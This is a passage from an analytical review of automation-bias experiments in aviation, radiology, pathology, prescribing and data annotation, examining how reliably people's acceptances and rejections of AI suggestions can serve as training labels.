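Skitka's experiment gives another reason to doubt that people always use their attention well. Students with the aid were not significantly better at following the moving target than those without it, and found the work just as difficult. If checking less freed any of their attention, it did not visibly improve their tracking, the task that needed attention most.

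Even where Moray and Inagaki's defence succeeds, it only clears the operator of blame. In the one-minute example, a sensible operator accepts every suggestion, so the logged accept rate is 100% even though 5% of the suggestions are wrong. If the error rate rose to 9%, she should still accept everything, and the logged rate would stay the same. Stronger reasons for not checking therefore make her acceptances less informative about errors.

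The consequences of an error also change when someone reuses the operator's acceptances as labels. She was weighing a minute of her own time against a ten-minute repair. A developer who trains a model on those acceptances may spread one of the errors to thousands of other users, which she wasn't considering when she accepted it.

### Cadets who kept their own answers

Most of these experiments test whether people follow wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also counted the times people did not follow correct advice, which they call *algorithm aversion*. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

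Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct. Their main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

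| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

By this count, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of all trials, including those in which that kind of mistake was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. These figures are closer to b, but they still appear to leave out people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

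The rejection counts should be read with even more caution. Only a change of answer counted as following the AI, so a cadet who first answered correctly and then saw the AI agree appears to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the later rounds, and half of the recommendations were correct, then about 200 of their 229 rejections were agreements. That would leave about 30 genuine rejections of correct advice, compared with 20 cases of following wrong advice. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, and the same estimate for them leaves about 300 genuine rejections, or fewer if they had improved since the practice, compared with 143 cases of following wrong advice.

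The West Point figures are therefore weak evidence of how common algorithm aversion is. The decisions Berger and colleagues analysed are better evidence that it happens, since people who disagreed with a correct AI usually didn't switch to its answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a deadly example, in which the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

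Rejections are therefore unreliable labels too, and they can be much worse than acceptances. In every thousand suggestions, operators of the hypothetical Assistant 1 reject 90 correct ones and 70 wrong ones. A developer who labelled every rejected suggestion as an error would mislabel 56% of them, whereas labelling every accepted suggestion as correct would mislabel only 3.6%. Correct suggestions are so much more common than wrong ones that rejecting even a small share of them can produce more false error labels than true ones.

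Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. That is plausible, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the groups differed in other ways. The public also did little better than guessing during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

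Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read a sentence saying that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing). The adviser described as better tested was no more likely to be right. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would be sensible to trust a better-tested adviser more.

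### From the simulator to real work

Workload can also affect how often operators accept prompts to use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators handle four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could hand tasks over to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, on their own initiative or in response to a prompt. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but they complied with more prompts when their workload was higher. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel lighter.

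A study of 17 people could easily miss a modest effect of trust, and switching automation on when prompted isn't quite the same as accepting its answer. But the link with workload is what we would expect if the attention account is right. It also suggests that an assistant's accept rate could rise during a busy week even if the assistant hasn't changed.

An airline or a hospital can't learn its own wrong-acceptance rate from these experiments. The experimenters decide how often the aid fails, and for the students in Skitka's study it failed on 12 events out of 100, far more often than an airline would tolerate. People may check less when failures are rarer, which would make the real rate higher. But pilots in a real aircraft might check more because their lives are at stake, which would make it lower. A simulator can't show which effect is larger. Most sessions are also short, whereas a programmer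 may use the same assistant all day for months.

The experimenters also choose the errors. All the pilots in the 1998 study acted on the false fire message, but hesitating during an engine fire can be fatal, and most airliners can fly with one engine shut down. The same pilots might have questioned a false message about the cabin temperature. The 100% rate is for that message in that simulator and can't be applied to false alarms in general.

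Checking was also unusually easy in these studies. Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. A radiologist, by contrast, may have nothing to check a suggestion against until biopsy results come back.

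## Experiments in radiology and clinical decisions

In most clinical experiments, doctors judge images or messages like the ones they handle at work. The researchers have to know the right answers, so they use cases that other doctors have already settled. Some researchers invent the AI's suggestions, while others use a real product and pick cases it got wrong.

### Mammograms with invented suggestions

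Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a fictitious AI system. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 | Highest possible accept rate |
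| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 79% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 74% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. The most experienced readers, who averaged over 15 years of experience according to RSNA, still chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more unnecessary tests.

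A hospital could log an acceptance whenever the radiologist's category matched the suggested one. The published averages give only an upper limit on the number of matches for the 12 wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could also have chosen a different wrong category. If every wrong answer on those cases matched the suggestion, the least accurate group would have had the highest acceptance rate. The inexperienced readers would have accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and 80.2% of the wrong ones, so no one could have used their acceptances to tell which suggestions were right.

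An error rate of 30% is far higher than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, so the totals over all 40 mammograms are a poor guide to practice. The results for wrong suggestions alone depend less on the error rate, although radiologists who noticed several errors may have become warier than they would be of a good product. A more serious problem is that nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been hard cases that the radiologists would have got wrong on their own.

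Three of the same researchers took part in a larger study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In it, 92 radiologists categorised each breast in 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, close to the results for the less experienced groups in the first study.

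This paper also reports that when the radiologists agreed with the AI, its suggestion was wrong 23% of the time. Since 27% of all the suggestions were wrong, human review removed very little of the error. The radiologists seem to have agreed with about three-quarters of the suggestions, judging from the published percentages. When they disagreed, their own answer was wrong 70% of the time. A developer who used these decisions as labels would therefore get bad data from both the acceptances and the rejections. The radiologists also left the suggestion unopened in 16% of the tasks, so some of the agreements were coincidences.

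### False marks and missing marks

Many products mark places on an image and leave the overall judgement to the doctor. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop or branch of a blood vessel.

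The three least experienced radiologists, residents with a year or less of work on brain imaging, rated the falsely marked spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 for three board-certified neuroradiologists.

The residents also recommended follow-up scans for 22 of the 30 false marks, compared with 10 when they read the same spots unaided. If a hospital counted a follow-up scan as acceptance of the mark, its log would include the 22 but not the 10. It would also record that the neuroradiologists accepted 9 false marks. They had recommended follow-up for 11 of the same spots without AI, so a reader of the log would wrongly blame the program for their caution.

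The program still helped the residents find real aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with its marks. A hospital that switched the program off to protect residents from false marks would lose that benefit.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Legal concerns are therefore another reason a doctor might accept a suggestion without believing it. More experience would not remove this reason, because the doctor already recognizes that the mark is probably wrong.

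Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the program misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*, using mammograms and a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

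These are omission errors, so no accept log would contain them. A hospital that scored the AI by its agreement with the final report would often count the missed cancer as a correct all-clear.

Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases with the AI, 0.44 times a second against 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to reduced search effort. Reduced effort may be part of the cause, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems small beside a near-halving of the detection rate. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, a possibility Parasuraman and Manzey raised about operators who look at evidence without taking it in.

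Taib and colleagues also included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Oddly, the readers got more of these right with the AI than without it. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly judged healthy, rose from 21% to 39%. This conflicts with the aneurysm study, in which false marks misled the residents and did not affect the specialists.

Taib's readers may have treated some of the marks as reassurance. The program scored each mark out of 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case in which the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it on their own, but only two did so with the AI. The study counts a score of 35 as a false alarm, but a radiologist could easily take it to mean a low suspicion of cancer.

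### What the 7% in the pathology study means

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) showed 28 pathology experts 20 images of tissue and asked what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. The experts first answered alone, then answered again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells.

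The experts made 560 assessments with the AI. In 38 of them, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong estimate to the wrong side of the cutoff. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They compare it with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across several medical specialties.

This 7% is not comparable to the 80% error rate of Dratsch's inexperienced readers after wrong suggestions. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including every case in which the AI was right, but an expert could make this kind of error only if the AI was wrong and the expert had been right before.

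The paper does not report how many of the AI's estimates were on the wrong side of the line, so the experts' error rate after a wrong estimate could vary widely. Each image produced 28 assessments, so the 38 errors must have come from at least two images with wrong estimates. If there were exactly two, the experts had at most 56 opportunities to make the error and made it in at least 68% of them. If there were ten, they had at most 280 opportunities, and the rate could be as low as 14%. Conversely, a high error rate after wrong suggestions looks much lower as a share of all readings. Dratsch's inexperienced readers gave wrong answers after about 80% of wrong suggestions, but this happened in only about 24% of all their 40 readings.

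Even with the right denominator, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one answer above 25% and one below. A group that answered twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

The AI also led an expert to correct a wrong estimate in 29 assessments. A log of final answers would record these corrections and the 38 errors as 67 agreements with the AI. The log would also miss partial influence. In the statistical model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI suggest 60% would end up at roughly 37%. The software would log a rejection or an edit because 37% is well short of the AI's answer, even though the AI had moved the expert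 across the threshold that determines whether the sample is suitable for sequencing.

### Samples in which half the women have cancer

Experimenters usually include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than doctors see in practice, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe a few errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how this affects readers. Three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They worked in pairs and discussed any case that either reader had flagged, first without an AI and six weeks later with one.

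| | Cancers caught | Healthy women passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed that cancer was common and unintentionally started flagging cases they would normally have passed, which is known as the prevalence effect. This is sensible because a doubtful shadow is much more likely to be cancer when half the women have it. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since the original readers also had earlier images and information about symptoms that the study radiologists lacked.

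Adding the AI moved the radiologists back towards ordinary screening. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold, a score of 40 out of 100, to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. When the radiologists could see the AI's scores, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed. They were still better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue, because they wrongly recalled far fewer healthy women. These figures give a d′, a measure of this ability, of about 1.3 without the AI and 1.75 with it.

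In the AI session, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. Of the 168, 57 were of cancers. If the AI had flagged none of these cases, a log would record all 168 decisions as agreeing with it, though about a third were wrong.

Prevalence also changes how often an AI's all-clear is wrong. In this sample the AI passed 482 women, of whom 118, or 24%, had cancer. If about 6 in every 1,000 women had cancer, close to the number radiologists with AI support detected in Sweden's randomised screening trial, only about 0.2% of the same program's all-clears would be wrong. Radiologists in real screening could therefore accept every all-clear without opening the image, and about 99.8% of the acceptances in the log would be correct.

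Experiments with invented suggestions tend to exaggerate how often an AI is wrong, but they can understate the share of wrong flags when a disease is rare. Kim and colleagues use a prevalence of 2% for brain aneurysms and an AI that detects 91.2% of them and correctly passes 83.5% of healthy people. For every 1,000 people, this AI would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 162. Kim and colleagues conclude that one flag in nine is a real aneurysm, but their figures give one in ten. About 90% of flags would therefore be wrong in practice, a higher share than in the experiment.

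The threshold of 40 also helps explain the odd result about false marks. Taib and colleagues used software from the same company, so the marks that scored 35 in their healthy case would have counted as an all-clear in the Swedish study. Two-thirds of their 60 cases were cancers. Working alone, their readers flagged most of the healthy cases in question, so the low scores may have reassured the readers.

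### Prescribing alerts and drafted replies

The assistants in these studies read images, but hospitals have used simpler ones for much longer, such as software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested medical students on a simulated system of this kind. They told the students that its alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check the drug reference themselves.

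According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. If the starting error rate was the same in both cases, the system would prevent more errors than it caused as long as it was wrong less than about 40% of the time. Most real systems should easily be accurate enough, which is a fair argument for using them, but this doesn't justify treating the resulting prescriptions as evidence that the alerts were right.

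Students who obeyed a false alert failed to prescribe a safe drug. The software would log this as a successful alert, since the student saw the warning and withdrew the prescription. If the system gave no warning about a dangerous drug and the student missed the danger too, the software would log an ordinary prescription. Hospital logs of overridden alerts don't reveal these errors either.

*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of a much older kind of assistant, the computer program that interprets heart tracings. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. This acceptance rate is lower than most of those from simulated mammography, perhaps because these doctors knew the patient as well as the tracing. The drugs could also make the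 wrong diagnosis look confirmed to anyone who later read the patient's record.

Language models have brought this problem to written work. In 2025 Biro and colleagues reported a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, yet most said the drafts were safe to use.

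A log would record each flawed draft that went out unedited as a full acceptance. But the wrong-acceptance rate is probably higher than 35% to 45%, because a physician can edit a draft and leave the error in. If a physician makes the greeting friendlier but overlooks a wrong dose, the error still goes to the patient, while the log records an edit, which looks like evidence of careful review.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a different result in hospital pilots of such drafts, where clinicians used few of them and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The two findings are compatible if clinicians mostly edit for length and tone, which is plausible because the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Clinicians may also be more careful with patients they know than with invented ones. Researchers often measure this editing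 by how much of the text changed, but that doesn't show whether clinicians corrected errors or only adjusted length and tone, because correcting a dose may change a single character.

### Physicians with a language model's advice

Few trials have tested physicians who get diagnostic advice from a language model, and *Augmentation or erosion* found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it either did not ask it the right questions or did not believe its answers.

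The same review includes a trial in which some of the model's advice was deliberately wrong. The physicians had been trained in AI literacy, but the wrong advice still misled them. The training may have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but a hospital can't assume that doctors who have taken a course will catch a model's errors.

Doctors seemed to show too little trust in one trial and too much in the other. The same doctors can make both errors, as did the people in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed.

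*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents received wrong risk estimates from a language model. The researchers scored the residents' BI-RADS categories separately from their recommended next steps for the patient. The wrong estimates significantly reduced the accuracy of the recommendations. The categories also became less accurate, but that drop could have been due to chance. In 19.4% of the cases in which residents had correctly identified the category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate, which scoring the category alone would not have shown.

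A log of BI-RADS categories would have shown these residents correctly disagreeing with the AI, but the patient would still have received the care that the AI's error implied. Measuring whether doctors follow an assistant therefore requires recording both the answer they enter beside the suggestion and what they do next.

### Experience

Experience helped in most of the studies, including Dratsch's on mammograms and Kim's on brain scans, and the more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study relied less on the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category. When the AI's answer came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered suggestions 41.7%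 of the time, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect of experience in a much larger group. They measured experience by how recently and how often a radiologist had read mammograms, and more than half of the participants read fewer than ten a week. Dratsch's study included people with over 15 years of practice, so the larger study may have had too few experts to show the difference. But Dratsch's expert group had only five members and Pesapane's had two, so the size of the benefit of experience is very uncertain.

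Experience may also protect against false marks more than missing ones. Kim's specialists ignored false marks, but Taib's readers, with a median of 14 years in the job, lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity when the AI failed to mark a cancer. An expert can examine a false mark and recognise it as harmless, but has nothing to examine when a mark is missing. Similarly, training reduced commission errors among Skitka's students but left their omission errors unchanged.

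### Time pressure

Only the pathology study varied time pressure directly. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the images. The experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also gave more weight to the AI's estimates overall when the countdown was on.

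With so few errors in each condition, the identical counts are weak evidence that time pressure doesn't affect how often people accept wrong advice. A countdown is also an artificial source of time pressure; as Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists usually feel pressed because of the number of samples waiting for them. The larger errors are consistent with the attention explanation from the cockpit studies, and a log that recorded only whether the expert accepted the advice would not have shown them.

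Doctors can also choose to spend less time on a case when they have an AI's help. Kim's radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with the marks and 179 without. In the Swedish study, the average time two readers took to read a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13. Hospitals want this saving, and some of it must come from doctors not examining what the AI has already covered. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that decisions were more accurate when radiologists spent longer than average on a case, although slower readers may also be more careful in other ways.

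### Explanations

The studies disagree most about the effect of explanations. Pesapane's radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions when they saw only the AI's answer and 17.8% when they also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the AI. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heatmap, others a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion, and others neither. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

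The design of Pesapane's experiment may have favoured the heatmaps. The readers assessed the same mammograms in three sessions, first unaided, then with the AI, and finally with the AI and the heatmaps, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The heatmaps also came from a real AI whose suggestions the researchers had altered. If a heatmap reflected the AI's original conclusion, it might not have matched the altered category, and an attentive reader could have noticed. If the AI had made the error itself, its heatmap would have matched the error. In the larger study, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand.

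Other results are also discouraging. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Explanations only reduced the loss to about 9 points. In Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a researcher named Yi says that explanations pointing to part of a chest X-ray made doctors trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was right. Explanations can evidently make a wrong suggestion seem either more or less credible.

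Where heatmaps do reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions, they could also lower the overall accept rate, as the written reasons did in *Think Before You Accept*. In Pesapane's study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and halving the accept rate for those suggestions would have lowered the overall rate by about 5 or 6 percentage points if nothing else had changed.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

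Pesapane's team also tested whether doctors follow the AI's errors less often when they commit to an answer first. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists gave their own reading before they saw the AI's. They then changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the cases, hardly less than the 36.1% rate at which they followed the AI when its reading came first.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The denominator of the 33.9% includes cases where the radiologist had already given the wrong answer and so had no right answer to abandon. Unaided readers were right in 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If they did equally well on the altered ones, they gave up a right answer about 39% of the time when they had one. That is considerably worse than in Berger's data, where people who had first disagreed with a wrong AI switched to its answer about 20% of the time.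 There were only six radiologists, so a few suggestible ones could explain the difference.

A first answer is useful even if it doesn't prevent the error. If the hospital stores it, someone can later see that the radiologist chose 4 and changed her mind after seeing the AI's suggestion of 2.

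## Experiments on people who check machine-made labels

Annotators label the datasets that developers use to train and test models. Their answers are labels from the start, whereas a radiologist reads a mammogram to help a patient, and her answer becomes a label only if someone collects it later. Many annotators now confirm or correct labels that a machine proposes, a practice known as *pre-annotation*. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system, observes that people increasingly check labels from language models instead of producing every label themselves.

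If an annotator confirms a wrong label, a model trained on that label learns the error, and any model that makes the same error gets credit for it on a test that includes the label.

### Coders who could see the earlier code

Survey organisations faced this problem decades ago. They convert written answers, such as a cause of death, into standard codes, and a second coder checks the first coder's work. In *dependent verification*, the second coder sees the first coder's code. In *independent verification*, the second coder codes the record from scratch, and someone compares the two codes.

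In the 1980s, Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* summarised what the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics had learned from comparing the two methods. In some cases dependent verifiers agreed with as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw (b), but they almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one (so a was close to 100%). These verifiers were checking other people's work, so the tendency to confirm doesn't depend on any special trust in machines.

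Harris also shows that missed errors can let bad batches pass quality control. In his example, a verifier checks 90 records from a batch, and the batch passes if she finds no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes are wrong, the batch passes about 5% of the time when she catches every error and about 71% of the time when she misses half of them.

People who check existing labels can realistically miss half of the errors. In experiments reported in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), coders who could see the codes they were checking missed at least 50% of the errors. The same researchers studied listers, who walk through a neighbourhood to update a list of its homes. The listers added only 81% of the missing homes. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* found that listers also tended to leave in homes that did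 not belong on the list.

Lyberg and colleagues proposed four principles to explain such errors, which *Bias in the Loop* later applied to AI suggestions. People try to save mental effort, so they accept an entry without fully evaluating it. They use rules of thumb instead of weighing each case. They can let their liking for a source, or their trust in it, override their reasoning. They also expect a system to behave logically, so they assume an entry has a reason even when they can't see one.

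Independent verification avoids these problems, but it costs more, is harder to organise, and introduces errors of its own. Harris did not recommend it for everything. Dependent verification worked better for items that need little judgement, such as age and place of birth, while independent verification was much more accurate for medical codes.

### Ten tables of emissions data

*Bias in the Loop* found a similar divide between easy and difficult checks. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure attributed to the AI, such as 533 for the company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (those along its supply chain, excluding the electricity it buys). The worker had to say whether the figure was correct.

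Experts had decided the correct answers beforehand, so the workers' decisions could not affect the ground truth. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, imitating the kinds of errors a language model had made on such tables.

They also randomly varied three conditions, which gave eight groups. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. Half saw three wrong suggestions on the first three tables, while the rest saw three right ones. Half could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

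| Error in the suggestion | Share of workers who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelt or invented value, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The catch rate fell as the errors became more plausible. A number with confused digits isn't in the table, so a worker can catch it by looking there. A value from the wrong cell is in the table, so she also has to check the row and column. A value that breaks a definition can pass both checks, and she will reject it only if she understands the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. For errors that broke a definition, b was 69%.

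A single wrong-acceptance rate can therefore hide large differences between types of error. Suppose half of an assistant's errors are confused digits and half are broken definitions. At these catch rates, b would be about 44%. If the developer then eliminated the digit errors, the assistant would make half as many errors, but b would rise to 69% because only the broken definitions, which people catch less often, would remain.

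Each of these percentages comes from very few tables, so differences between the tables may explain some of the gap. Workers also struggled with a BlackBerry table on which the suggestion was right. Only 21% gave the right answer, which required knowing that companies can report emissions from electricity in two ways. Difficult rules evidently lead people to reject good labels as well as confirm bad ones.

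Workers took about 55 seconds per table whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and whether they judged it correctly or not, so the time they spent would not have helped identify which decisions to distrust.

Three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to how people handled the later ones. The researchers suggest that workers either already had fixed beliefs about AI or judged each table separately. Three tables may also be too few to change anyone's trust. The bonus had no clear effect either. It was small and most people could not win it, but a larger one might not have helped much, because a bonus doesn't correct a worker's misunderstanding of a rule.

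Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably confirmed more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between the groups may be responsible. They point out that AI researchers probably view AI favourably and may therefore miss errors when they check their own systems' labels.

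The requirement to type in a correct value made workers accept more wrong suggestions, the effect emphasized in the paper's abstract, but it also made them reject fewer right ones. In a simple comparison of the groups, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, 68% against 66%, a statistically significant difference. The paper's regression, which adjusts for workers' age, sex, attitudes and other characteristics, shows no change in accuracy. Neither analysis suggests that the requirement made the labels worse overall.

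The extra typing seems to have made workers more willing to accept everything, without changing how well they judged the labels. *Think Before You Accept*, by contrast, had students give reasons for acceptances as well as rejections, and they became more discerning. Most assistants resemble the emissions task because accepting takes one click and correcting takes work, which raises the accept rate for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers suggest having one group of annotators judge the labels and another supply the corrections.

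Everyone in this experiment received suggestions, and some of the 69% who confirmed a value that broke the definitions might have chosen the same value without them.

### Wrong labels confirmed and missing labels never added

The emissions task covered only figures already on the screen. In many labelling tasks, annotators also have to notice what the machine left out. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured both kinds of error before language models were common annotation tools. They had 18 clinicians, mostly senior medical students, mark every medical concept in a set of hospital notes and link each to one of more than 400,000 vocabulary entries.

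In the second stage of the study, most of the clinicians received notes in which software had already marked the easier terms and suggested entries for them. The software covered 76% of the concepts, and 85% of its suggestions were correct. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions. The median clinician also accepted 17% of the wrong ones, but individuals ranged from 8% to 58%. Skill did not explain the range, because the clinician who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage.

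Acceptance was quite a good guide to correctness for these suggestions. The gap between a and b was about 82 percentage points, far wider than in the mammogram experiments, perhaps because the clinicians could compare each entry with the sentence it came from. They did worse when the software marked something that was not a medical concept, such as the word "sister". The five clinicians who saw such marks kept a third of them on average.

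The larger problem was that clinicians with suggestions missed more of the concepts the software had not marked. They added a median of 58% of these, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. That comparison alone would be weak, because only three clinicians worked without suggestions. But Levy and colleagues also compared the clinicians with their own work in the first stage, when nobody had pre-marked notes. Those who then received suggestions found 12% fewer of these concepts on average, while those who didn't found 4% more. In the exit survey, all the clinicians who had suggestions said the marks made it easier to find the remaining concepts.

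The notes contained 449 concepts. At the median rates, a clinician with suggestions would confirm about 9 wrong entries and fail to add about 45 missing concepts. Without suggestions, she would have missed about 28 of those 45. By this rough estimate, the suggestions caused about 17 omissions, nearly twice the number of wrong entries she confirmed.

The suggestions also prevented errors. Clinicians working without the software found and correctly labelled only 86% of the concepts that it got right. A hospital that wants its notes indexed might well accept this trade-off. The trade-off is worse for a developer, who already has software that finds the easy concepts and needs people to label the others.

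Missing labels also distort tests. One note mentioned a clot in the right side of the heart, which the software had not marked. Every clinician without suggestions marked it, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. If a developer tested programs against one of the incomplete sets of labels, a better program that found the clot would be penalized for a false alarm, while the old software would not be penalized for missing it.

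Machine labels may cause fewer omissions if people see them only after making their own judgements. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked in this order, and a language model then picked out some examples that they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. An expert reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed.

### Why more annotators do not average the errors out

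Developers often have several people label each item and take the majority answer. This works well against random errors. If five annotators each independently mislabel 20% of items, the majority is wrong on only about 6%. Harris's agency relied on this principle when it had three coders independently code samples of death records. A code chosen by all three was right 98.5% of the time, compared with slightly under 80% when only two agreed.

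A shared suggestion makes annotators' errors *systematic*, meaning they lean in the same direction. If each of five annotators has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong label, the majority will accept it about 84% of the time, so voting gives a worse result than asking one person.

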